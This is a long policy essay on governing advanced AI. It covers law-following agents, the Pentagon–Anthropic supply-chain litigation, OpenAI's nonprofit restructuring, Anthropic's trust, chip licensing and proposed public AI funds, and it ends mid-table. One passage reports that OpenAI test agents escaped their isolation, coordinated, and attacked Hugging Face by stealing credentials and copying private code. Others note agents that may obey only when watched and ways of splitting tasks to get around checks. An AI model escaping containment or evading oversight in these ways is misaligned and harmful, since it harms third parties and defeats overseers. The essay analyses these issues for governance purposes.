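Suppose instead that a human warden orders an AI agent to write the note. An agent acting as a henchman would weigh the warden's wish against the risk of discovery, and might delete the record afterwards. A law-following agent would refuse to forge the doctor's instruction or withhold the treatment. It would also refuse the same order from the governor, who has no authority to give it either. The warden could still write the note by hand, so the refusal protects the prisoner only if the warden cannot easily bypass the agent.

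The warden could also split the task, asking one agent for a sample doctor's note and telling another that the doctor has changed the prescription. Each request might look lawful on its own. The second agent would catch the trick only if it had to confirm the change with the doctor. Law-following agents therefore need ordinary safeguards, such as records that the warden cannot alter and a second person's approval for dangerous decisions.

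Because immunity often protects governments from lawsuits, *Law-Following AI* recommends testing agents before they take sensitive government jobs. Congress could also declare that an official act by an untested agent has no legal force. An executive branch that tested its own agents would have a reason to pass ones that would break the law on its orders, so the testers would need to be independent. The proposal limits only one of the five rights, management. Nobody could direct an agent to break the law, but the same companies would still own the models and decide who may use them.

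The greatest technical difficulty is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will obey the law or keep to any other limits. An agent may obey the law during a test and break it later, when the circumstances differ or it can tell that nobody is watching. A legislature can give an agent a duty by passing a law, which is easier than ensuring that the agent complies. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the technical problem and the legal status of agents.

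### When the law is unclear or unjust

The prison order is an easy case because the rule is settled. When lawyers disagree, an agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares and act on them in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide instead. But many rules that bind officials are unlikely ever to come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some things that affect real verdicts, so it could not treat an order as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence, bribe a juror or obtain a presidential pardon.

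An agent that refused to do anything possibly illegal would be useless, so the proposal lets agents take some legal risk, which should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If an agent is 80% sure that a deadline allows another day, it can reasonably file a form tomorrow. But it should not stop a prisoner's medicine when it is only 80% sure that the law allows this, because it would be wrong one time in five and the harm could be permanent.

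Whoever interprets the law for agents gains power over what they do. A US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If agents had to accept these, a president could get an unlawful order carried out by having a lawyer call it lawful. If agents could reject them, they would be overruling an elected official on a point of law, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require that. Judges would also gain power, because one district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every agent in the country. The article suggests giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

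Unjust laws raise a different problem, because a law-following agent obeys them too. In an autocracy, it could report dissidents to the police or refuse to help them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this danger and accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. A narrower duty would reduce the danger by forbidding an agent to commit crimes itself without requiring it to report or prevent other people's.

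Developers could also train agents to refuse orders on moral grounds, but then a company's staff would decide on behalf of everyone who used the agent which laws were unjust. *Law-Following AI* does not rule out moral reasoning, but it prefers law as the main limit on agents because legislatures make laws democratically and courts can settle disputes about them. That is a good argument in a working democracy, but legal limits offer little protection after a successful coup, when the people who seized power write the laws.

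### AI as a fourth actor

While O'Keefe and colleagues would put agents under existing law, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would change how law and policy classify AI. They argue that governments regulate AI by comparing it to a product, a platform or infrastructure, and that each comparison is incomplete. Product safety rules, for instance, focus on when a system enters the market, and data protection law deals mainly with harm to individuals. Neither is well suited to a system that shapes the decisions of thousands of institutions at once.

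The model has four actors: people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. Five kinds of power move between them: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. An AI system counts as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A system that freezes bank accounts when it detects fraud can meet this test. A market does not, because its prices come from many people's separate decisions. The classification depends on what a system does in society, not whether it has a mind, and courts have long treated companies as actors on the same basis.

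The remedy draws on federalism and the separation of powers. Many centres at different levels would share authority over AI, and the four actors would continually check one another. In the frozen account example, the customer might have a right to human review, a regulator might inspect the system's error rate, and the bank might have to keep another way of detecting fraud. A second AI system could search for accounts that the first had frozen by mistake.

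Calling AI an actor risks giving the people behind it an excuse. The bank chose the fraud system and the supplier trained it, so much of the system's power is theirs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that institutions can come to depend on a system so heavily that removing it becomes very disruptive, which explains why its owners may not fully control its effects. But an AI system can check the state or a company only if they cannot simply replace it. For example, a minister whose agent refuses an unlawful order may look for a supplier with a more obedient one.

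### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove limits on the military's use of Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose. The US military already had Claude on classified systems. It kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC.

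In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation allows the government to stop its contractors from using Claude as well. The Pentagon acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
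| Early ruling | Granted Anthropic an injunction on 26 March | Refused to block the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck the designation down in August | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She held that the designation broke the statute and violated the First Amendment, because it punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

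Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the contrary ruling in Washington. The majority held that the government did not have to show malice. It accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after deployment. The majority also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Judge Henderson dissented.

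The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new limits, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That worry is reasonable, since a commander needs to know before an operation what the software will refuse to do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued on CNBC in November that companies in its supply chain develop weapons, so a model they cannot use for that work is a risk. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had answered in May that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first.

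On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In late November the request was still pending and the designation remained in force.

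The idea of law-following AI supports part of each side's case. A law-following agent would refuse unlawful surveillance no matter who ordered it. It would also carry out lawful military orders that its developer disliked, including orders to operate an autonomous weapon if the law allowed one. This supports the Pentagon's objection to letting a company set the limits, and suggests that Congress should set them for both the company and the Pentagon. The idea does not justify punishing a company for its views. A customer can refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but the designation goes further by restricting what other companies may use when they work for the government.

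The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every developer trains its models, and most can update them. If that influence and a few refused tasks are enough to establish a risk, officials could make a similar case against almost any AI supplier. Developers would then have reason to fear that officials would treat an agent's refusal of an unlawful order as evidence of risk. Congress could remove much of this fear by requiring the government's AI agents to follow the law, because refusing unlawful orders would then be part of the service the government had bought.

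Anthropic could at least take the dispute to judges whom the Pentagon could not dismiss. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A small contractor that depended on military sales would probably give in before a court could rule. In Pettit's terms, the Pentagon dominates such a contractor unless courts can reliably stop it from misusing its power to designate suppliers.

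### Can one law bind very unequal powers?

Judges can enforce the law against a powerful actor only if they can work out what it has done and make it stop. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. An AI system far more capable than any person or institution would break that assumption.

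Oversight normally combines several checks. A central bank, for example, publishes minutes, its head answers legislators' questions, and politicians can replace the head. If the minutes are vague, the other two checks remain. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI system, all these checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. They may not understand its reasons or be able to tell whether its answers are true, and it may find a way round their sanctions.

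Rost tests this on an imagined superintelligent system that people can formally override and whose limited mandate they must periodically renew. Even if the system tries to do its job, the arrangement fails at least four of six tests for structural reasons. The system cannot justify its decisions in terms citizens can follow, and it keeps a power to interfere in their lives that is not effectively controlled. Its mandate tends to grow because it does so many things better than other institutions, and if it breaks down, everything that depends on it could fail too.

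One objection is that a superhuman ruler is bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on these tests, and that central banks, for instance, do well on accountability. This shows that the tests can tell institutions apart, but not that any superhuman ruler could pass them. Rost analyses only a single system and accepts that several systems checking one another might reduce some of the problems.

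Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about existing institutions. They argue that markets and democracies have dealt with enormous concentrations of power before, as when the US government broke up Standard Oil. If one company owned all AI labour, most voters would benefit from taxing or regulating it heavily, so politicians seeking their votes would have a reason to do it. Predictions that AI will permanently lock in one group's values often assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, and they point out that none has ever existed.

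They do not think equality requires giving AI systems the same political rights as people, even if the same law binds both. If every AI agent had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create enough voters to win an election. They suggest denying the vote to agents that only carry out a person's instructions, and perhaps capping the combined vote of agents with their own goals.

Their reassurance is weakest on enforcement. Standard Oil needed thousands of workers and had no army. Voters can decide to regulate an AI company, but officials and soldiers have to enforce the decision, and in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, those people work for the other side or have lost their jobs to AI. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with leaders. That would check leaders, but citizens would not control it, and it would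 disappear if developers made agents obedient.

Legal equality is therefore more likely to survive if courts and legislatures get capable AI of their own while they can still enforce their decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people will need trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones. A court with a system from a different supplier than the executive's might be able to understand a plan too complicated for its judges and clerks. The judges would still need to check whether their own system was reliable, for example by regularly giving it cases whose answers they already knew.

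## OpenAI's nonprofit as guardian of a shared interest

Courts and legislatures check AI companies from outside, but OpenAI's founders tried to build a check into the organisation itself. They gave a charity control of the technology, with all of humanity as its beneficiary. The charity would act as a guardian, holding advanced AI in trust for ordinary people so that they would not have to govern it themselves.

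Agafonow and Pérez (2026) assess this arrangement in *OpenAI and the new commons tragedy of artificial general intelligence*. Drawing on scholarship about the commons, they treat OpenAI as a bundle of property rights and compare it with a nonprofit corporation. Some AI experts consider a nonprofit corporation a more trustworthy developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Agafonow and Pérez map the causes of OpenAI's behaviour with Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme for classifying objects and processes. They conclude that the rules meant to keep investors from meddling in OpenAI's decisions have failed.

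### Developers who add a danger

Agafonow and Pérez compare the race to build the first AGI with Hardin's pasture, but they call it an "additive" tragedy. Herders take grass from a shared stock, whereas developers who neglect safety add a danger to a shared world, much as a factory adds smoke to the air. At worst, the race could end with an AGI that nobody controls, or with one that a warlike or profit-seeking group keeps for itself. Hardin had already described pollution as the tragedy of the commons in reverse.

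Suppose five companies can each skip a safety step. A company that skips it gains 10, perhaps because it can release a model sooner, but each of the five loses 6 from the added danger. Skipping the step therefore leaves a company 4 better off than taking it, whatever the others do. If all five skip it, however, each gains 10 and loses 30, ending up 20 worse off than if all had taken it. A company that takes the step while the other four skip it does worse still, losing 24.

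Fishers and irrigators often escaped this trap by talking to one another and agreeing on rules. AI companies could do the same, but most of the people at risk are not AI companies. Suppose each skipped step causes a loss of only 1 to each company and 100 to the public. The five companies could make binding rules and still agree to all skip the step, because each would gain 10 and lose only 5, while the public would lose 500. An agreement among developers protects other people only if someone negotiating it has a duty to them, and OpenAI's charity was supposed to have that duty.

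In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also lists a commitment to avoid uses of AGI that concentrate power.

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that even a faithful guardian could do much. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models a world in which safe AGI is possible and some funders will accept lower profits to fund it. An organisation with such funders still cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that for-profit companies release, because it can only compete with those products for users. Agafonow and Pérez's benchmark, a pure nonprofit, has the same problem. It has no shareholders to resist, but its restraint protects hardly anyone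 if it never reaches the frontier.

### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, OpenAI said in its 2016 application for tax exemption that it planned no commercial products and no joint ventures with for-profit companies, and promised to make its research freely available. Sam Altman, one of four founding directors, had lent it $10 million.

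A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could buy control of OpenAI. Its directors ran it, and state attorneys general, who supervise charities, could sue them if they neglected its purpose. The public generally has no right to sue over how a charity pursues its mission, even when the charity exists for everyone's benefit.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft's return was capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it got no seat on the nonprofit's board. Profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary and had the sole right to govern any AGI it built. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's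 technology did not cover AGI.

In terms of the five rights, investors could withdraw a limited share of the profits, while the nonprofit kept management, exclusion and alienation. But the nonprofit had little besides those rights, because the staff, the models and the money were in the subsidiary. The nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

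### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and nearly all the staff threatened to accept. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

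The rules hadn't changed and Microsoft still had no vote, but it could hire the people without whom OpenAI would have been worth very little. The threat of mass resignation can restrain a ruler, but here it defeated the board that was supposed to restrain the company. The staff had respectable reasons, since the board had explained very little, but many also held equity whose value depended on the company's survival. A guardian needs more than the legal right to dismiss a chief executive if the workforce and the main funder can leave together.

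The episode and the negotiations that followed support Agafonow and Pérez's conclusion. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without caps on profits. That December, OpenAI proposed to let a new corporation run the business while the nonprofit gave money to health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

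### What the attorneys general secured

Critics petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) replied that the petition's legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly. By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider other interests besides its shareholders'.

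| Structure | Who appoints and removes the company's directors | Who can veto its decisions | Who can give up or sell control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's own board | The same board | No shares to sell; charity law protects the assets |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, on everything | The nonprofit's board, within charity law |
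| Proposal, December 2024 | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | Nobody on the nonprofit's behalf | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation, October 2025 | The nonprofit appoints; it or two thirds of shareholders can remove | The nonprofit, on safety and six kinds of major change | The nonprofit's board, after notice to the attorneys general |

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the nonprofit's powers. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It must approve any sale of the company or its main assets, any change to the mission and any new shares with a right to vote for directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even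 if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

*Not For Private Gain*, a campaign against the restructuring, judged this outcome much better than the original proposal but worse than the old structure. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI and its claim to profits above the caps. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would take growth of about 16.6% a year and, if the number of shares stayed the same, would raise the company's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion. The campaign worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public would be better off with caution.

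Shareholders also gained the power to remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have to support a removal. That figure would fall to 78% if new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%. Shareholders cannot choose the replacements, so they could not take over the board this way, but directors may hesitate to put the mission first if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

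The nonprofit's board can also give up its special shares. It must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the plan. The agreement gives the state time to object but no automatic veto, so the state might have to go to court to stop a sale.

These conditions qualify Agafonow and Pérez's verdict. The nonprofit's own rules did not restrain investors, but two public officials recovered part of what it was about to lose. The paper argues that an organisation's internal rules must fit the law that governs it, and criticises the EU's AI Act for regulating applications of AI but not the development of AGI.

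### The safeguards in their first year

The best evidence that the nonprofit's powers are real came from testimony in a lawsuit to undo the restructuring. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI and now a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charity. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the leadership and an end to the new structure. At the trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance from the company.

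On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) noted that an antitrust claim was still unresolved. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. OpenAI's lawyers had presented evidence that Musk agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract large investors.

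A harder test came in July. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

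The Safety and Security Committee's role in these decisions is unclear. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, although it has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. This division of labour is strange because the committee that can overrule the company on safety belongs to the nonprofit.

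The boards also overlap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the nonprofit's board in September 2026, which met the requirement to have two directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine sit on both, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit that critics published in October. When the nonprofit reviews the company's decisions, most of its directors are therefore reviewing their own decisions. Several also have ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in such companies. California's attorney general is investigating the attack on Hugging Face, so an outside authority is again examining problems that the nonprofit may have missed.

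Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has become the largest charity in the United States. In March the foundation promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year, about 0.6% of its $167 billion but far more than the $7.6 million it gave in 2024. Grants can spread the benefits of AI, but they give recipients no say over the models. In 2025 a temporary advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended that the nonprofit consult communities extensively about how AI affects them, but the board's advice was not binding.

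### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is smaller. The trust, which dates from 2023, selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. In January 2026 they appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee, while two founding trustees left. Earlier appointments to the company's board include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

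The Trust avoids two weaknesses of OpenAI's structure. The trustees do not get richer if Anthropic moves faster, and they do not supervise a board on which most of them also sit. But they have no large block of ordinary shares to vote, and Anthropic describes them as advising on risks without mentioning any power to halt a release. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, their main recourse would be to choose different directors, and the model could be released before they had done so. Anthropic's original design also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

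The Trust has not faced an open conflict like OpenAI's in November 2023, so nobody knows how it would fare in one. If trustees removed a popular chief executive, they too would risk staff leaving for a competitor. Anthropic's right to be consulted about new trustees may make such a conflict less likely, but it could also lead the Trust to choose people who are unlikely to start one.

Neither guardian gives the people it protects any of the five rights. Members of a data trust can leave it, but people have no similar way out here, because refusing to use ChatGPT or Claude does not protect them from an accident with the next model. In Pettit's terms, the public depends on the guardian's good intentions unless someone can hold the guardian to them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to doing this for OpenAI. Both are elected, but people in other countries cannot vote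 for them.

### Tight control of chips and isolation of AGI

Agafonow and Pérez rely on government controls rather than better charities. They want governments to control critical technology, such as the most advanced chips, as tightly as uranium and to reserve it for authorised AGI laboratories. They also want mandatory "cyber sandboxes", sealed computing environments that keep an AGI away from outside systems. Regulatory sandboxes, by contrast, let companies try out products in the real world under a regulator's supervision.

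Controlling access to chips could solve the problem of the five companies by penalizing any that skip the safety step. A company comes out 4 ahead by skipping it, so any guaranteed penalty above 4 would make taking the step the better choice. Losing access to chips would be a far larger penalty than that. This control is also practical, because compute is easier to track than data or published weights.

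Authorising fewer laboratories would not have the same effect. On a pasture, the damage from an extra animal is split among the herders who share the grass, so when there are fewer herders, each bears more of it. The harm from an AI accident is not split among the licensed laboratories. If only one of the five companies had a licence, all five would still lose 6 each in an accident. The licensed company would still gain by skipping the step, unless the lack of competitors made a quick release worth less than 6 to it. That may well happen, and it is the best argument for having few laboratories, but someone would still have to inspect them.

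The comparison with uranium is also limited because hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses use advanced chips for work that has nothing to do with AGI. A strict licence for every chip would make public projects like Apertus depend on the licensing office's approval. Licensing only clusters above a certain capacity would do less harm. For example, a rule that applied only to clusters able to reach SB 53's computing threshold for a frontier model within 100 days would exempt JUPITER.

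Isolation is hard to achieve, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The agents escaped from the sandbox that was supposed to contain them, and OpenAI had not run its usual monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests. A legal duty would have given the company more reason to contain the agents, and could have required outside inspectors to try to break out of the sandbox before each test. But isolation protects the public only from the AI. The people who run a sealed laboratory can still use the system, and they may be the only ones who can. Davidson and colleagues fear that insiders in that position could stage a coup.

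Whoever chooses the authorised laboratories would also gain power. *Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which also builds on Ostrom, shows this in how it divides the five rights. The licensing institution would normally hold the right of exclusion, a developer could sell its rights only with that institution's approval, and state-employed experts would have the final say on commercial release. Developers would have less power than they do now, but a government that controlled the institution could license its friends and close a laboratory that displeased it. The essay *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure* similarly warns that a state could use nationalised laboratories for authoritarian ends or war, and calls for independent and democratic oversight.

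The danger is serious, but it depends on how governments design the licence. A law could make the criteria public, let refused laboratories appeal to a court and reserve some of the controlled chips for public research. It could also give outside auditors access to the sealed systems and require more than one authority's consent to open or close a laboratory. OpenAI's history suggests also requiring authorised laboratories to have a safety board with its own staff, no financial stake in the company and no members who also help to run it.

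## Public shareholding in AI companies

OpenAI's nonprofit holds about a quarter of the company's shares in humanity's name, but the public cannot claim the income from them or vote on how the nonprofit uses them. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund held for the benefit of a population, could give people a more direct stake. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one that would hold half the shares of every large AI company in the United States. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the same day, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

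### Which companies would pay

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. AI income includes money from running AI data centres, making chips and other equipment for them, building advanced robots, and developing or selling models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 is above this training threshold, and the larger Apertus model is just below it. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods improve.

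The definition covers much more than frontier developers. Nvidia would have to pay, and so would a manufacturer with $250 million in sales of warehouse robots. Businesses that spend more than about $25 million a year on AI would have to report their suppliers to the tax authorities, which would make it harder for suppliers to hide sales.

Many of the companies also run other businesses, so the bill would make them separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days. The AI company could not run, lend to, share directors with or belong to another kind of business. Google would have to separate its models and data centres from most of its other businesses. Amazon apparently could not keep its 14.6% of Anthropic while running an online shop. Companies usually need much longer than 90 days to divide their staff, contracts and computers, but the tax would be due at the deadline even if they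 had not finished.

### Half of every class of shares

To give the Treasury a 50% stake, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The Treasury would then hold 100 of 200 shares. The company would lose no cash, and an investor who owned 10 shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. To give the government a fraction *r* of the total, a company with *N* shares must create *rN*/(1 − *r*) new ones.

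The bill adds a levy on later shares, although Sanders describes the tax as one-time. Whenever a company issued 10 shares to an investor or employee, it would have to issue another 10 to the fund, so the government's stake would stay at half as the company grew.

Sanders's fund would receive the same proportion of every class of shares, because classes often carry different votes. At Anthropic, for example, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders use that vote to elect three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The fund would presumably get half of the founders' votes. But if the Trust's rights did not count as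 a class of shares, the fund could influence the choice of only three directors.

### Seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Senate majority leader would supply candidates for four seats: the chair and the members for labour, AI expertise and public safety or national security. The speaker of the House would supply candidates for the vice-chair and the members with experience of investment funds and of privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

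Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to a company's charter. Most proposals need a majority, so a holder of exactly half the votes can block them but cannot pass them alone. But the commission would often have a majority of the votes cast, because many small shareholders never vote. If the fund voted all its shares and 80% of the others voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

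Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to train a model, release it or replace staff with it. To influence those decisions, the commission would elect as many directors as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The bill does not rank the five goals, so the directors would have to choose between them when they conflicted. For example, a safe, profitable model that replaced 100,000 call-centre workers would serve some of the goals and damage others.

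### A thousand dollars each

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund could at first pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. This is consistent with an annual payout of five per cent of the $7 trillion, which would be $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of about 340 million people.

The bill does not guarantee anyone that payment, because it authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less costs, on both direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. Alaska makes a similar choice with its Permanent Fund, which it set up in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue and which now holds more than $89 billion. Five per cent of that would be about $6,000 for each resident, but the dividend in 2025 was $1,000, because the state spends most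 of what it draws from the fund on public services. In 2022 the dividend was $3,284.

It is also unclear how companies would find the cash. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Anthropic's public offering in November valued it at around $1.5 trillion, so a dividend of 5% of that value would cost it $75 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nvidia earns far more, but fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends close to 5% of their market value.

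The fund could raise cash for payouts by selling shares. Roll Call reports that the bill would forbid this, but the text only provides that no payout shall require a sale, which may leave the commission free to sell. Selling 5% of its shares each year would reduce a 50% stake to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose the votes attached to the shares sold.

### Smaller stakes from the companies

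Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller public stake. In July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia is worth about $800 billion. They object that Altman's fund would run down. Selling a tenth of the shares every year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if share prices rose 10% a year, but would leave no shares in the fund. They prefer a permanent fund, and think even Sanders's fund would fall far short of the government's needs.

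Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company had not yet disclosed the baseline or the rules for governing the fund.

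The size of the fund's stake could depend heavily on how those rises are counted. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company's value triples to $4.5 trillion. If each step is half of the baseline, the company has passed four steps and the fund could hold 13%, worth $585 billion. If each step is 50% above the last, the company has passed only two and the fund could hold 9%, worth $405 billion. In either case, the board could decide to add nothing.

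The table compares these stakes by assuming that each pays out 5% of its value a year, divided equally among Americans. Anthropic has not promised to divide its money this way.

| Stake | Value | Yearly payout per American | Who would hold the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
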